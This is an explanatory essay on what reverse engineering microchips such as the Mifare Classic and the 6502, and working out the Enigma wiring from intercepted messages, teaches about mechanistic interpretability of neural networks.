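# What reverse engineering of chips, cipher machines and ancient mechanisms teaches about interpreting neural networks

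## Reverse engineering and neural networks: the basic terms

Reverse engineering means working out how an existing artifact functions by examining it, without its design documents. People have done this with microchips whose makers kept the designs secret, with cipher machines (largely from intercepted messages) and with a corroded bronze mechanism from antiquity. Since the start of the 2020s, some AI researchers have also used the term for their work in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Neural networks are an unusual target for reverse engineering because people design the training process, but nobody decides in detail what the finished network will compute.

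Whether the phrase fits a neural network depends on the definition. *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) defines it as extracting knowledge from "a human-made artifact", and explains that it is called "reverse" because other people discovered that knowledge first. The paper also quotes the standard legal definition, from a 1974 US court case, in which the investigator starts with a known product and works backward to the process behind it. A neural network fits neither definition well. Its developers know the process, since they wrote it, but they lack an account of the product. Nobody had that account earlier and then lost or hid it.

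*Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* (2000), from the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering, defines reverse engineering as analysing a system to identify its components and their relationships, and to represent it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. This definition requires the system to have parts but not a designer, so it can cover both chips and neural networks.

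### Decomposition, description, validation

Reverse engineering has three steps, which a clockwork kitchen timer can illustrate. The first is decomposition. Someone who has never seen inside a timer takes off the casing and sorts the contents into parts: a coiled spring, a train of gears, a small rocking piece that catches one gear tooth by tooth, a notched disc, a hammer and a bell. The goal is a functional decomposition, a division into parts that each have a separate role. Sawing the timer into one-centimetre cubes would also produce parts, but no cube would have a role of its own. Decomposition is easy here only because the pieces that come apart in a timer already have separate roles.

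Description gives each part's role. The spring stores energy from winding. The rocking piece lets the gears advance one tooth at a time, which sets the pace. The disc turns with the dial, and when its notch comes around, the hammer can strike.

So far the description fits what the investigator saw, but a wrong description might fit just as well. To validate it, the investigator derives predictions that could turn out false and tests them. If the rocking piece sets the pace, removing it should let the dial race back to zero. If the notch frees the hammer, filing a second notch a quarter of the way round a sixty-minute disc should make the bell ring fifteen minutes early. If the timer does neither, the investigator has to go back, possibly all the way to the first sorting of the parts. Removing or disabling a part to see what changes is called ablation, or lesioning when neuroscientists do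 it to brains.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation that repeats one small operation many times. The unit that performs the operation is called an artificial neuron. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, introduces the simplest kind with the example of deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. The neuron has three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, for whether the weather is good, whether your partner will come, and whether the festival is near public transport. It multiplies each input by a number, called the input's weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. With weights of 6, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 5, good weather is enough by itself (6), but the other two inputs together are not (4). If the threshold is lowered to 3, the neuron also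 outputs 1 in bad weather, provided your partner will come and the festival is near public transport.

A reverse engineer who found only this toy example's weights of 6, 2 and 2 and its threshold of 5 could work out that the first input alone determines the output, but not that this input represents the weather. Weights of 100, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 50 give exactly the same behaviour, so quite different numbers can implement the same rule.

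The neurons in the rest of the chapter give graded outputs. Each adds its bias, a constant equal to the negative of the threshold, to the weighted sum. It then passes the total z through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to 0 when z is very negative, close to 1 when z is large, and rises smoothly in between. Because the function is smooth, a tiny change in a weight makes only a tiny change in the output, and training relies on that.

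Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The textbook's example classifies handwritten digits. It has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, then 30 neurons in a middle or "hidden" layer, then 10 output neurons, one for each digit. The network chooses the digit whose output neuron has the highest value. A neuron's value for a given image is its activation. Activations change from image to image, but the weights stay fixed after training. With one weight for every connection and one bias for every hidden and output neuron, this network has 23,860 adjustable numbers. Researchers call these numbers parameters or, more loosely, weights, even though some of them are biases.

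Training sets those numbers. They start out random. A program runs some images through the network, compares the ten outputs with the correct answers and computes an error,

C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y − a‖²,

where y is the desired output for an image, a is the actual output, and the sum runs over n images. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce C, and the program moves every weight slightly in that direction. Then it does the same again with other images. This is gradient descent. In the textbook's run the program went through 50,000 images ten at a time, thirty times over, which comes to 150,000 rounds of correction. On 10,000 images kept out of training, the network classified 9,129 correctly after the first pass and 9,542 at its best. The size of the step matters a great deal: with steps about thirty times larger, accuracy stayed near one in ten,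 which is what guessing would achieve.

Large language models are produced by the same kind of process. They take in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and output one token at a time. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) describes a recent model from the French company Mistral that has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and was trained for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors. It has about 42 million times as many parameters as the digit network. Mistral later released the weights for download, as Stanciuc reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), so an outsider with enough hardware can look at every one.

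### What people choose and what training settles

People choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers and neurons, the connections between them and the function that each neuron applies. They choose the data and the objective, which is the measure of error that training reduces. They also choose the step size, the number of passes and the method for drawing the random starting values. They do not choose the resulting weights, such as the number on the connection between a given pixel and a given hidden neuron. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also distinguishes the rules of training, which the company's researchers design, from the specific behaviours that result, which they do not. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 post by the AI company Anthropic, says that the models' strategies therefore "arrive inscrutable to us,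 the model’s developers".

The digit network shows that having written the program helps little in understanding how the network works. Four output neurons would be enough to encode ten digits, since four yes-or-no values give sixteen combinations, yet ten output neurons work better. The textbook's tentative explanation is that certain hidden neurons may each detect one piece of the outline of a zero, and the output neuron for zero adds up their evidence. Pieces of outline are clearly relevant to whether the digit is a zero, but hardly relevant to the leading binary digit of the answer. The textbook then warns that nothing forces the network to work this way. So the person who wrote the 74-line program, and could inspect all 23,860 numbers, had described a mechanism without validating it.

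### The network as a compiled program

Mechanistic interpretability got its vocabulary from a comparison with software. Programmers write source code, with named variables and comments. A compiler translates it into a binary, a string of instructions for a processor, usually discarding the names and comments. Reverse engineers of software start from the binary and try to recover something a person can read. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) matches the elements of that situation with those of a neural network. The first two columns below give the main rows of his table, and the third applies them to the digit network.

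| Compiled program | Neural network | In the digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights | The 23,860 trained numbers |
| Processor or interpreter | Architecture | The 784–30–10 layout and the rule each neuron applies |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations | The neurons' values for one image |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Possibly one hidden neuron, possibly a combination of several |

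A feature, in the last row, is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a particular mixture of neuron values).

Olah uses the comparison to argue that understanding a network is possible. Nobody can do it by trying every input. Even if every pixel were pure black or pure white, the digit network would have 2^784 possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to try, but programmers can still understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of what the network does on every input.

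The harder part of his argument concerns variables. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, so a reverse engineer has to divide the program's memory into variables and find out what each one holds. In the same way, Olah argues, a weight describes how one activation affects another, and it is meaningful only to someone who understands both. He concludes that breaking activations into independently understandable pieces is arguably the central task. He ranks it above finding modules because a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory does not divide into coherent variables strikes him as "terrifying".

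Interpretation therefore depends mostly on decomposition, which is also where the comparison is weakest. Program memory is tidy partly because tidy layouts are easier for programmers to think about and partly because they suit the hardware. A trained network has a counterpart only to the hardware reason. The function that each neuron applies tends to make single neurons convenient places for features, but many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features. Olah also takes some comfort from the fact that people often come to understand compiled operating systems, even though these are enormous. But people wrote those systems for other people to maintain.

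According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his approach from methods that highlight which pixels mattered most to an image classifier. The term's first explicit definition, in 2021, compared the work to turning binaries back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe now count four uses of the term. The strictest requires a causal account of how a network gets from input to output, while the loosest covers all interpretability research on AI.

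### The network as an evolved organism

Some researchers compare neural networks to living things instead, because nobody designed the mechanisms inside either. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) liken their difficulties to those of biologists. Evolution produces intricate mechanisms from simple principles, and a simple training algorithm written by people seems to do the same. They still describe their goal as reverse engineering. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra (2023) grants that training is not biological evolution but uses the comparison to warn that a structure in a finished network may be a leftover that has lost its original function, like the human tailbone.

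She gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers kept such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, even though the neurons look like something the classifier needs. A part of a kitchen timer is probably there for a reason, but this is less certain for a part of a network. The same doubt applies to at least one piece of hardware, an electronic circuit that an evolutionary search produced without a designer.

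### Five questions for every case

Silicon, intercepted messages, bronze and trained weights have so little in common as materials that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions.

1. What could the investigators observe? A person may have the whole object open on a bench, or only what comes out of it. For neural networks this varies with the owner. Downloadable weights expose everything in the finished network, but Saphra complains in Quanta Magazine that the insides of proprietary models are hard to get at, and that saved copies from partway through training are rarer still.

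2. What were the parts? Gears are separate objects before anyone studies them. The variables in a program's memory are not, and someone has to find the boundaries.

3. What did the investigators know beforehand? The IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering has a separate term, "design recovery", for reverse engineering that adds outside information and knowledge of the field to what the system itself shows. Prior knowledge of the makers, the purpose or the usual way of building such things can do a good deal of the work, and accounts of a success may pass over it.

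4. How did they check that they were right? The best check is ground truth, a correct account of how the system works that is known independently of the method under test. Without one, investigators have to fall back on predictions, as with the second notch in the timer's disc.

5. What did it cost in time, people and tools? Samuelson and Scotchmer observe that extraction can be cheap or costly, fast or slow, depending on the artifact. Much of a factory's know-how never leaves the factory with the goods, they point out, whereas a chip carries its circuit design inside it and a program in binary form holds its information for whoever will spend the time.

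## How an integrated circuit is read back from the silicon

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wires between them. The transistors, which act as switches, lie in the lowest layer, and the wires run through one or more layers of metal above them. A handful of transistors wired together make a logic gate, which computes a simple function such as AND (the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1) or XOR (the output is 1 if exactly one input is 1). A gate called a flip-flop stores a single bit, and a row of flip-flops that holds one number is a register. Apart from stored data, the gates and their connections determine what a digital chip does, so investigators first try to recover a netlist, which is a list of the components and their connections. They can do this by visually examining the chip, but the process destroys it.

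Reverse engineers can use a netlist to copy the chip or simulate it. Understanding the chip takes further work, because the netlist does not show which gates belong together or what they are for.

### Opening the Mifare Classic

The Mifare Classic is a contactless card made by NXP (formerly Philips) and used for London's Oyster travel card, among other things. It encrypted its radio traffic with a cipher that the company kept secret for 14 years while shipping more than a billion units. Outsiders knew of no software version to take apart, so Nohl, Evans and colleagues (2008) recovered the cipher from the silicon in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*.

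The team dissolved the plastic card in acetone, which took about half an hour and left a bare chip of roughly one square millimetre. Then they polished the layers away one at a time with very fine sandpaper or polishing emulsion. Each layer took minutes, and polishing was easier to control than chemical etching. The layers are so close together that even a slight tilt cuts through several at once. Casting the chip in a block of plastic made it easier to hold level, but some tilt remained. The team therefore took several sets of photographs, each showing parts of several layers, and their software assembled each complete layer from the pieces.

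The chip had six layers, with the transistors at the bottom. A standard optical microscope at 500x magnification was enough to photograph them. The team stitched the pictures together with Hugin, a free program for making panoramas. They configured it for almost no change in viewing angle between pictures and marked a few matching points by hand.

### Recognising gates and tracing wires

The chip contains several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types of gate. Chip designers usually assemble logic from a fixed set of ready-made cells, so every copy of a cell has the same shape. The team built a library of these shapes. For each type they pointed out one example, and a program found all the others by template matching: it compares the example with every position in the image and gives each position a similarity score. The score was normalised cross-correlation,

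r = Σ (f − f̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ (f − f̄)² · Σ (t − t̄)² ),

where t is the brightness of a pixel in the example, f is the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the image, and the bars denote averages. A perfect match scores 1. Subtracting the averages and dividing by the spread cancels differences in brightness and contrast, which uneven polishing had left all over the pictures. The program also tried rotated and mirrored versions, and it searched for the largest gates first because some of them contain smaller gates as building blocks. The whole chip took under ten minutes.

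People then worked out what each type of gate computes. A program could have done this, but the team judged that writing one was not worth the effort for about 70 types.

They reconstructed only part of the chip. Memory and radio equipment fill about half of it, and the cipher needs only about as much logic as 400 of the simplest gates. They knew that the key was 48 bits long and that the cipher was a stream cipher, which produces a stream of bits to combine with the message. It therefore had to include at least a 48-bit register and some XOR gates. They found both in one corner of the chip on their map of gates, along with a component that had an output but no input, so it was probably a random number generator. Without knowing what the card was for, they would have had no reason to start in that corner.

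The team traced the connections between these gates by hand, which was slow and, by their own account, "fairly error-prone". They caught mistakes by checking the same wires more than once and by using statistics. The cipher passes some of the register's bits through a filter function built from small blocks, each of which turns a few bits into one. In a sensibly designed cipher, each block outputs 0 for half of its possible inputs and 1 for the other half, since otherwise the output would reveal something about the register. If a block lacked this balance, the team had probably traced it wrongly. This test assumes that the designers were competent, and it misses some errors, such as swapping two of a block's input wires, which leaves the balance unchanged.

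Later the team wrote scripts to trace the wires automatically. These found over 95% of the metal connections, measured against the hand tracing.

### What the recorded communication added

The netlist still did not fully specify the cipher. The team had skipped the control logic, so they did not know the timing or the order in which data entered the register. They add that even with complete knowledge of the hardware, they would not have known what data each memory cell holds. There was the same gap in what could be learned from the weights of the cheese-festival neuron.

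They filled in these details by recording the communication between a card and a programmable reader. They guessed that the secret key and the card's identification number enter the register one after the other. To test this, they changed both slightly and noted which altered pairs the card and reader still accepted. They could derive the order of the inputs from the pattern, as well as the structure of the register, which they had already found under the microscope.

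The cipher turned out to be compact. At every tick of the clock the 48-bit register shifts by one place and fills the free place with the XOR of 18 of its bits, and the filter function turns 20 of its bits into one bit of output. The team confirmed that the register runs through all 2^48 − 1 non-zero states before it repeats. That is also evidence for the wiring, because a register with one of those 18 connections missing, or one extra, could not do it. (The polynomial that describes the feedback would have an even number of terms, so it would be divisible by x + 1, and the cycle would be shorter.)

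Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008) at Radboud University in the Netherlands recovered the same cipher without opening a chip. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, they studied the communication between cards and readers with a home-made device that imitates a card and costs about €40. The device let them put the register into any state. They changed one bit at a time to find out which bits feed the filter function. A bit was an input if changing it changed the output, and probably was not if the output stayed the same for many different starting states. They found 20 inputs. They made educated guesses about the filter's internal layout from Hitag2, a similar NXP cipher whose description was already on the internet.

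The two reconstructions agree, but they were not independent. The Radboud group calls a 2007 talk by Nohl and Plötz a great stimulus. It also took the register's feedback rule from the American and German team, though it notes that it could have deduced the rule from other published information. The agreement about the filter's inputs is more impressive because the talk had not revealed them.

### Tracing all of the 6502

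The MOS Technology 6502, a processor from 1975, powered the Apple II, and close variants ran the Atari 2600 and the Nintendo Entertainment System. Its engineers drew it by hand, and according to the magazine Archaeology, the schematic's creator no longer knows where it is. Programmers knew what each instruction did, but hardly anyone outside the original design team knew how the transistors carried it out. In 2009 the graphics programmer Greg James and the brothers Barry and Brian Silverman set out to recover the chip's entire design, in a project called Visual6502.

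*Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes recovering a processor's circuit from photographs. James removed the packaging with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the surface in 72 overlapping pictures. He then took off the metal with other acids and photographed what lay underneath. The group traced the outline of every physical feature, layer by layer, and did not look for gates. A transistor forms where a wire of polysilicon (the layer just above the base) crosses a conducting region of the base, so a program can find all 3,510 transistors and their connections by intersecting the shapes, without any knowledge of what a processor is.

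James traced the shapes manually, in his spare time, from 11 November to 12 December 2009. The group had spent about two months on automatic methods, but Visual6502's *F.A.Q* explains that damage, dirt and ambiguous features made cleaning up the output more work than drawing the shapes properly in the first place. The model has over 20,000 components, and the group encountered only eight errors, all of which they spotted during the drawing. They attribute this to software that constantly displayed the state of the work, and to working only from images. In an earlier project on the Intel 4004, people had copied the original production masks into schematics by hand, and a long debugging phase followed.

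The simulation took longer than the tracing. The first version was running well by the end of December 2009, and work on the second version, including verification, lasted until May 2010. The group found checking bytes dull (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010), so it also traced the chip that produces the Atari 2600's television picture and connected a simulation of it to that of the 6502. An ordinary program supplied the contents of the game cartridge. By July 2010 the simulated chips were drawing Space Invaders, and the group's slides also include a picture from Pitfall. An enthusiast later loaded the 6502 netlist into a programmable chip, plugged it into an old Atari and ran games.

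A game is a demanding test because the processor must execute a long sequence of instructions correctly before anything recognisable appears, but it is not a complete test because no game uses every instruction in every situation. The slides call the model "100% accurate". Cox (2011), in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, more cautiously calls the transistor map "probably (very close to) correct". The simulation treats transistors as perfect switches. For example, when two disconnected regions come into contact, it gives both the voltage of the region with more components, which Visual6502 calls "completely non-physical". The simulation ran at about 27 clock cycles per second, compared with a million for the real chip.

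By 2010 the group had a working copy of the processor, but having the copy was not enough to explain how the processor worked. Michael Steil then studied the recovered circuit to find out, and he used it in a conference talk to explain some of the processor's undocumented features. Neuroscientists later tried their own methods on the simulated chip.

### Chips with billions of transistors

Current chips can have many billions of transistors. At James's pace of 3,510 a month, one person would need about 24,000 years to trace one billion. Their features are also too small for optical microscopes, so laboratories use scanning electron microscopes, which capture only a tiny part of the chip in each picture. Even the 6502 would have taken an estimated 7,200 shots to photograph through a 100x objective, instead of 72, according to the slides. The images of a modern chip often total hundreds of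 gigabytes.

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware and found that academic work is well behind the industry. Most covered manufacturing generations from 180 to 28 nanometres, which came into use between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered generations at 22 nanometres or below. The review suggests this is partly because researchers lack error-free methods even for the older chips.

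Errors matter because they carry over from each step to the next. If a speck of dust hides a connection, or residue from polishing distorts the next image, the netlist ends up with a broken wire or a short circuit. Each chip can be taken apart only once, so perfect results require several samples. Yet almost all published methods for analysing a netlist assume it contains no errors.

Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *SAMSEM*, worked on one part of the problem, detecting wires in electron microscope images. They started from Segment Anything Model 2, a neural network from Meta that outlines objects in ordinary photographs, and trained it further on images from seven chips. The training penalised wrong connections as well as wrong pixels, because a bridge one pixel wide between two wires changes the circuit, while a ragged edge does not. Their error rate counts only broken, joined,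 missing or invented wires. It was 75.6% before the further training. Afterwards it was 0.72% on new images of the same seven chips and 5.53% on seven chips that were not in the training data. The best earlier method they could reproduce had an error rate of 22.25% on those chips.

That is a large improvement, and it removes much of the manual adjustment for each new chip. But even 0.72% would leave thousands of errors on a chip with a million wires. Preparation and imaging, which can take weeks to months, are also unchanged. An operator has to stop removing material at exactly the right depth and choose the microscope settings, and different operators get different results. Karadağ and colleagues think the process is unlikely to be fully automated in the near future.

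### From a netlist to functional units

Reverse engineers call a newly extracted netlist a "sea of gates". When design software turns an engineer's description of a chip into gates, it discards the names, the boundaries between modules, and even the information that sixteen particular wires carry one number and which of them carries the first digit. An investigator studying a neural network with published weights starts at roughly this point. They don't have to photograph or trace anything, but they still have to find all the functional units.

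Investigators use several clues to work out which parts of a chip belong together. Connections tend to be denser inside a module than between modules, and related gates often lie close together. Flip-flops that obey the same control signal probably belong to the same register, and the separate digits of a number usually pass through similar logic. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how the field moved from evaluating such clues by hand to using graph theory and machine learning. Once someone suspects that a group of gates is, say, a 16-bit adder, a program called a solver can often prove it for every possible input. Such a proof is possible because "adder" has an exact definition.

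*Stealing Maggie's Secrets* (Klix, Albartus and colleagues, 2023) works through a complete example, a chip from the iPhone 7. The chip is a field-programmable gate array, whose wiring is set by a file it loads at startup, so the team could convert that file into a netlist without a microscope. The netlist had 5,046 gates. In 36 places a connection lacked a beginning or an end, and the team repaired these by hand after they understood the surrounding logic.

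Adders were a good place to start because on this chip they contain a chain of special gates that pass the carry from one digit to the next, as in addition on paper. The chain also shows the order of the digits, which the team's software could then use to order the digits in neighbouring registers. Automated methods found 35 arithmetic units, 118 registers and 160 groups of selectors, which choose among several inputs. By combining these methods with manual work, the team assigned 83% of the gates to some unit.

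The published methods failed on the control logic, which determines what the rest of the chip does at each moment. They look for small groups of gates that feed back into one another, but here more than 5,000 gates formed a single such group. After sorting part of it by hand, the team instead put an adapter board between the chip and the phone, recorded the signals going in and out, and replayed them in a simulation. They then had to deal only with the states the chip actually enters, rather than every possible state.

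They spent many weeks following numbers through the simulated chip and produced a short Python script that reproduced the recorded outputs. They knew from leaked schematics, the phone's software and patents that the chip drives the vibration motor, but they could not make sense of the script, so they gave it to a signal-processing expert. The expert recognised standard filters and a controller that corrects the difference between the motor's actual and desired movement.

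The project took months, many of them spent building tools. With the improved tools, the step from units to equations took days instead of weeks. The team also tried the whole method on an open-source signal-processing design, where they could compare the result with the documentation. The software assigned over 95% of the gates, and an expert who did not know what the design was drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one. This is good evidence that the method works on designs of that type. The tools did less well on processors, where the same wires serve many different operations.

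The iPhone team had little to check intermediate results against throughout their work, and they describe parts of it as "groping in the dark". *REVERSIM* (2023), which presents a test environment for studying how people do this work, cites the iPhone case as support for the view that success depends largely on the analyst's experience and cognitive skills. For the last stage, interpreting a recovered algorithm in its context, Karadağ and colleagues found only manual analysis by experts in the literature. The automated stages also call for caution, since they could reproduce key results from only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because the necessary material for the others had not been released.

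Since then, AI agents have taken over some of the work. *HWRE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language model agents can understand hardware they did not design, calls the step from layout to netlist "now mechanical". The agents wrote their own extraction programs and debugged them. However, they started from layouts, so they did not have to deal with the dust and tilt that complicate imaging a physical chip.

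*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents to turn netlists into readable hardware descriptions that a solver can check against the original. Giving a model the whole netlist at once was unreliable, and even larger models failed on some small controllers. The paper's method, which splits the netlist first, had a higher overall success rate on five new designs with all three models tested, though the results depend on how the netlist is split. Proving that the new description behaves exactly like the netlist is not enough, since a gate-by-gate copy would pass, so the paper also measures how much shorter the description is.

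## How the wiring of Enigma and the structure of Lorenz were worked out from messages

Codebreakers often have little more to work from than a machine's enciphered messages, whereas the teams that reverse engineered chips could examine the chips under a microscope. In the winter of 1932–33, Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma machine from such messages and some stolen paperwork. Nine years later, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in Britain worked out the structure of another German cipher machine, made by the Lorenz company, from intercepted transmissions alone.

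Rejewski knew roughly what was inside the military Enigma because the Cipher Bureau had bought a commercial one, so he could write down equations in which only the wiring was unknown. The British had no comparable knowledge of the Lorenz machine and had to infer how many wheels it had and how they moved.

### The path of the current through Enigma

Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, describes the machine and how he derived its wiring. An Enigma has 26 keys and 26 bulbs, one of each for every letter. When the operator presses a key, current passes first through the plugboard, where six cords swap six pairs of letters and leave the other fourteen unchanged. It then crosses three rotors. A rotor is a disc with 26 contacts on each face, and hidden wires join each contact on one face to a contact on the other, in an irregular order.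 The current then reaches the reflector, whose wires join its 26 contacts in pairs. The reflector sends the current back through the three rotors by a different route, then through the plugboard again to the bulb for the cipher letter.

Each key press also turns the right-hand rotor by one place out of 26, so pressing the same key twice generally lights two different bulbs. The other two rotors move much less often.

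Because of the reflector, if pressing x lights y, then pressing y with the rotors in the same position lights x. The recipient can therefore decipher a message by typing it into a machine with the same settings. At any given position, the machine swaps the letters of the alphabet in 13 pairs, a fact Rejewski relied on throughout his analysis. Mathematicians call any one-to-one rearrangement of the alphabet a permutation, and a swap of two letters a transposition.

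### Six letters at the start of every message

Until 15 September 1938, every German operator began the day by setting the rotors to a basic position and plugging in the cords as the day's key list prescribed. For each message he then chose three letters, the message key, which gave the rotors' starting position for that message. To send the key to the recipient, he typed it twice at the basic position and put the resulting six letters at the head of the message. Casselman (2009) explains in *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma* that the repetition protected against radio errors, since a recipient with a garbled key could not read the message.

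Every message of the day therefore began with six letters enciphered at the same six rotor positions. Call the six permutations A, B, C, D, E and F. Rejewski didn't know any of them, but he knew that the first and fourth letters came from the same key on the keyboard. Suppose the operator pressed an unknown letter x and got a in the first place and b in the fourth. Because A swaps letters in pairs, it also turns a back into x, and D then turns x into b. Doing A and then D takes a to b, whatever x was. Rejewski could thus observe the combined permutation AD, though not A or D separately.

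His own example uses three openings from one day:

- dmq vbn
- von puy
- puc fmq

The first and fourth letters show that AD takes d to v, then v to p, then p to f, which makes the fragment d-v-p-f. The second and fifth letters give the fragment o-u-m-b of BE, and the third and sixth give c-q-n-y of CF. With about 80 messages, every letter of the alphabet had usually turned up in every place, and the three permutations were complete:

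AD = (dvpfkxgzyo)(eijmunqlht)(bc)(rw)(a)(s)

BE = (blfqveoum)(hjpswizrn)(axt)(cgy)(d)(k)

CF = (abviktjgfcqny)(duzrehlxwpsmo)

Each bracket is a cycle in which every letter goes to the next and the last goes back to the first. A letter alone in its bracket does not change.

### Taking the products apart

The cycles come in pairs of equal length. AD has two cycles of ten letters, two of two letters and two of one letter. Rejewski proved that cycles must pair up this way whenever both permutations in a product consist only of swaps.

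An eight-letter example from Casselman shows why. The first permutation swaps a–h, g–f, b–c and e–d, and the second swaps a–d, b–f, c–e and g–h. Starting from a, the first swap leads to h and the second to g. From g the route goes through f to b, from b through c to e, and from e through d back to a. So the product has the cycle (a g b e). The letters passed on the way, h, f, c and d, form the other cycle, (h d c f), which runs through them in reverse order.

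The same picture shows how to go backward. If one writes the first cycle down and puts the second underneath it in reverse, the letters above one another are the pairs of the first permutation:

a g b e

h f c d

Someone who has only the product does not know where the lower row should start, so there are four possible alignments here. Two cycles of length n can be aligned in n ways. On the day in Rejewski's example there were 10 × 2 × 1 alignments for AD, 9 × 3 × 1 for BE and 13 for CF, which makes 7,020 combinations.

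To choose among them, Rejewski guessed that operators were lazy. Asked how a codebreaker could know the operators' habits before breaking the cipher, he answers that he generally does not, and makes up for it "with long tests, imagination, and sometimes with an ounce of luck". Some six-letter openings occurred several times in one day, so several operators had probably picked the same obvious key. F.L.C. (2005), in *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring*, works through four of these guesses:

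| Opening | Times seen | Already known of the key | Guess | Alignments it settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| syx scw | 5 | a ? ? | aaa | 13 × 3 |
| sjm spo | 3 | a ? c | abc | 9 |
| rjl wpx | 4 | ? b b | bbb | 2 |
| ldr hde | 2 | ? k k | kkk | 10 |

The first letter of the guess "aaa" followed from AD, where a and s are the only cycles of length one. A therefore has to swap them, so any message that opens with s has a key that begins with a. Guessing the other two letters fixed all 13 pairs of C, which gave the last letter of the next key, and so on. Together the four guesses remove the whole factor of 7,020.

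Wrong guesses could be detected, because once A to F are fixed, every message key of the day can be read off. If dozens of unrelated openings turn into keys a bored operator would choose, far more often than chance would allow, the alignment is right. Rejewski could now read the message keys but still not the messages, because he did not know the machine the keys applied to.

### Six equations

Rejewski wrote the path of the current as a product of permutations. S stands for the plugboard and N for the right-hand rotor. The middle rotor, the left-hand rotor and the reflector, with the way there and back, go into a single unknown Q. P is the permutation that moves every letter to the next one in the alphabet. It is there because the right-hand rotor has turned by one place at the first letter, two at the second, and so on. The superscript −1 means the reverse of a permutation, and the factors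 apply from left to right:

A = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹

B = S P² N P⁻² Q P² N⁻¹ P⁻² S⁻¹

and so on up to

F = S P⁶ N P⁻⁶ Q P⁶ N⁻¹ P⁻⁶ S⁻¹

Lumping the other rotors together works only if they stand still during the six letters. The middle rotor advances once for each full turn of the right-hand rotor, so they stand still on roughly four days in five.

The left-hand sides and P were now known, leaving six equations in three unknown permutations, S, N and Q. More than forty years later, Rejewski wrote that he did not know whether these equations could be solved without further data.

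Rejewski did describe an alternative that would have worked in theory. It required two days with the same or similar rotor settings but different plugboard settings, and he expected to find such a pair within several hundred days. There were 6 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 105,456 possible rotor settings, but any two days could match, and 400 days contain almost 80,000 pairs. He could have looked for a match by comparing cycle lengths, because the plugboard changes the letters in the cycles but not their lengths. Equal lengths would not have guaranteed matching settings, though, and even with the right pair of days there would have been many cases to check.

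In December 1932 the French Bureau of Ciphers gave the Poles tables of German Enigma keys, which the French had bought from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German armed forces' cipher office. Schmidt never supplied the wiring of any rotor, but the tables included the plugboard connections. Rejewski therefore knew S and never had to try solving the equations without it, which left only N and Q unknown.

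### Solving for the rotor

With S known, Rejewski could strip the plugboard and the outer shifts from each equation. He called the results U, V, W, X, Y and Z:

U = N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹

V = N P⁻² Q P² N⁻¹

and so on. V has the same structure as U with the letters relabelled, and the relabelling depends only on N. If he could find it, he would have the rotor. Unfortunately U and V each consist of 13 swaps, and there are 2¹³ × 13!, or about 51 trillion, ways to relabel one set of 13 swaps as another.

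So he multiplied neighbours together. The products UV, VW, WX, XY and YZ have long cycles instead of short swaps, and each is again a relabelling of the one before:

VW = H⁻¹ (UV) H

WX = H⁻¹ (VW) H

where H = N P N⁻¹. The unknown Q has dropped out. In the example that F.L.C. reproduces, UV, VW and WX each consist of two cycles of 13 letters. One can write the cycles of VW under those of UV in 2 × 13 × 13 = 338 ways, and each is a candidate for H. Comparing WX with VW gives a second list, and the correct H must be in both. Rejewski found this procedure tedious and shortened it with tricks he did not disclose.

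The equations also contain a check, because the products must all have the same cycle lengths. If they did not, Rejewski knew he had either miscalculated or picked a day on which the middle rotor had moved.

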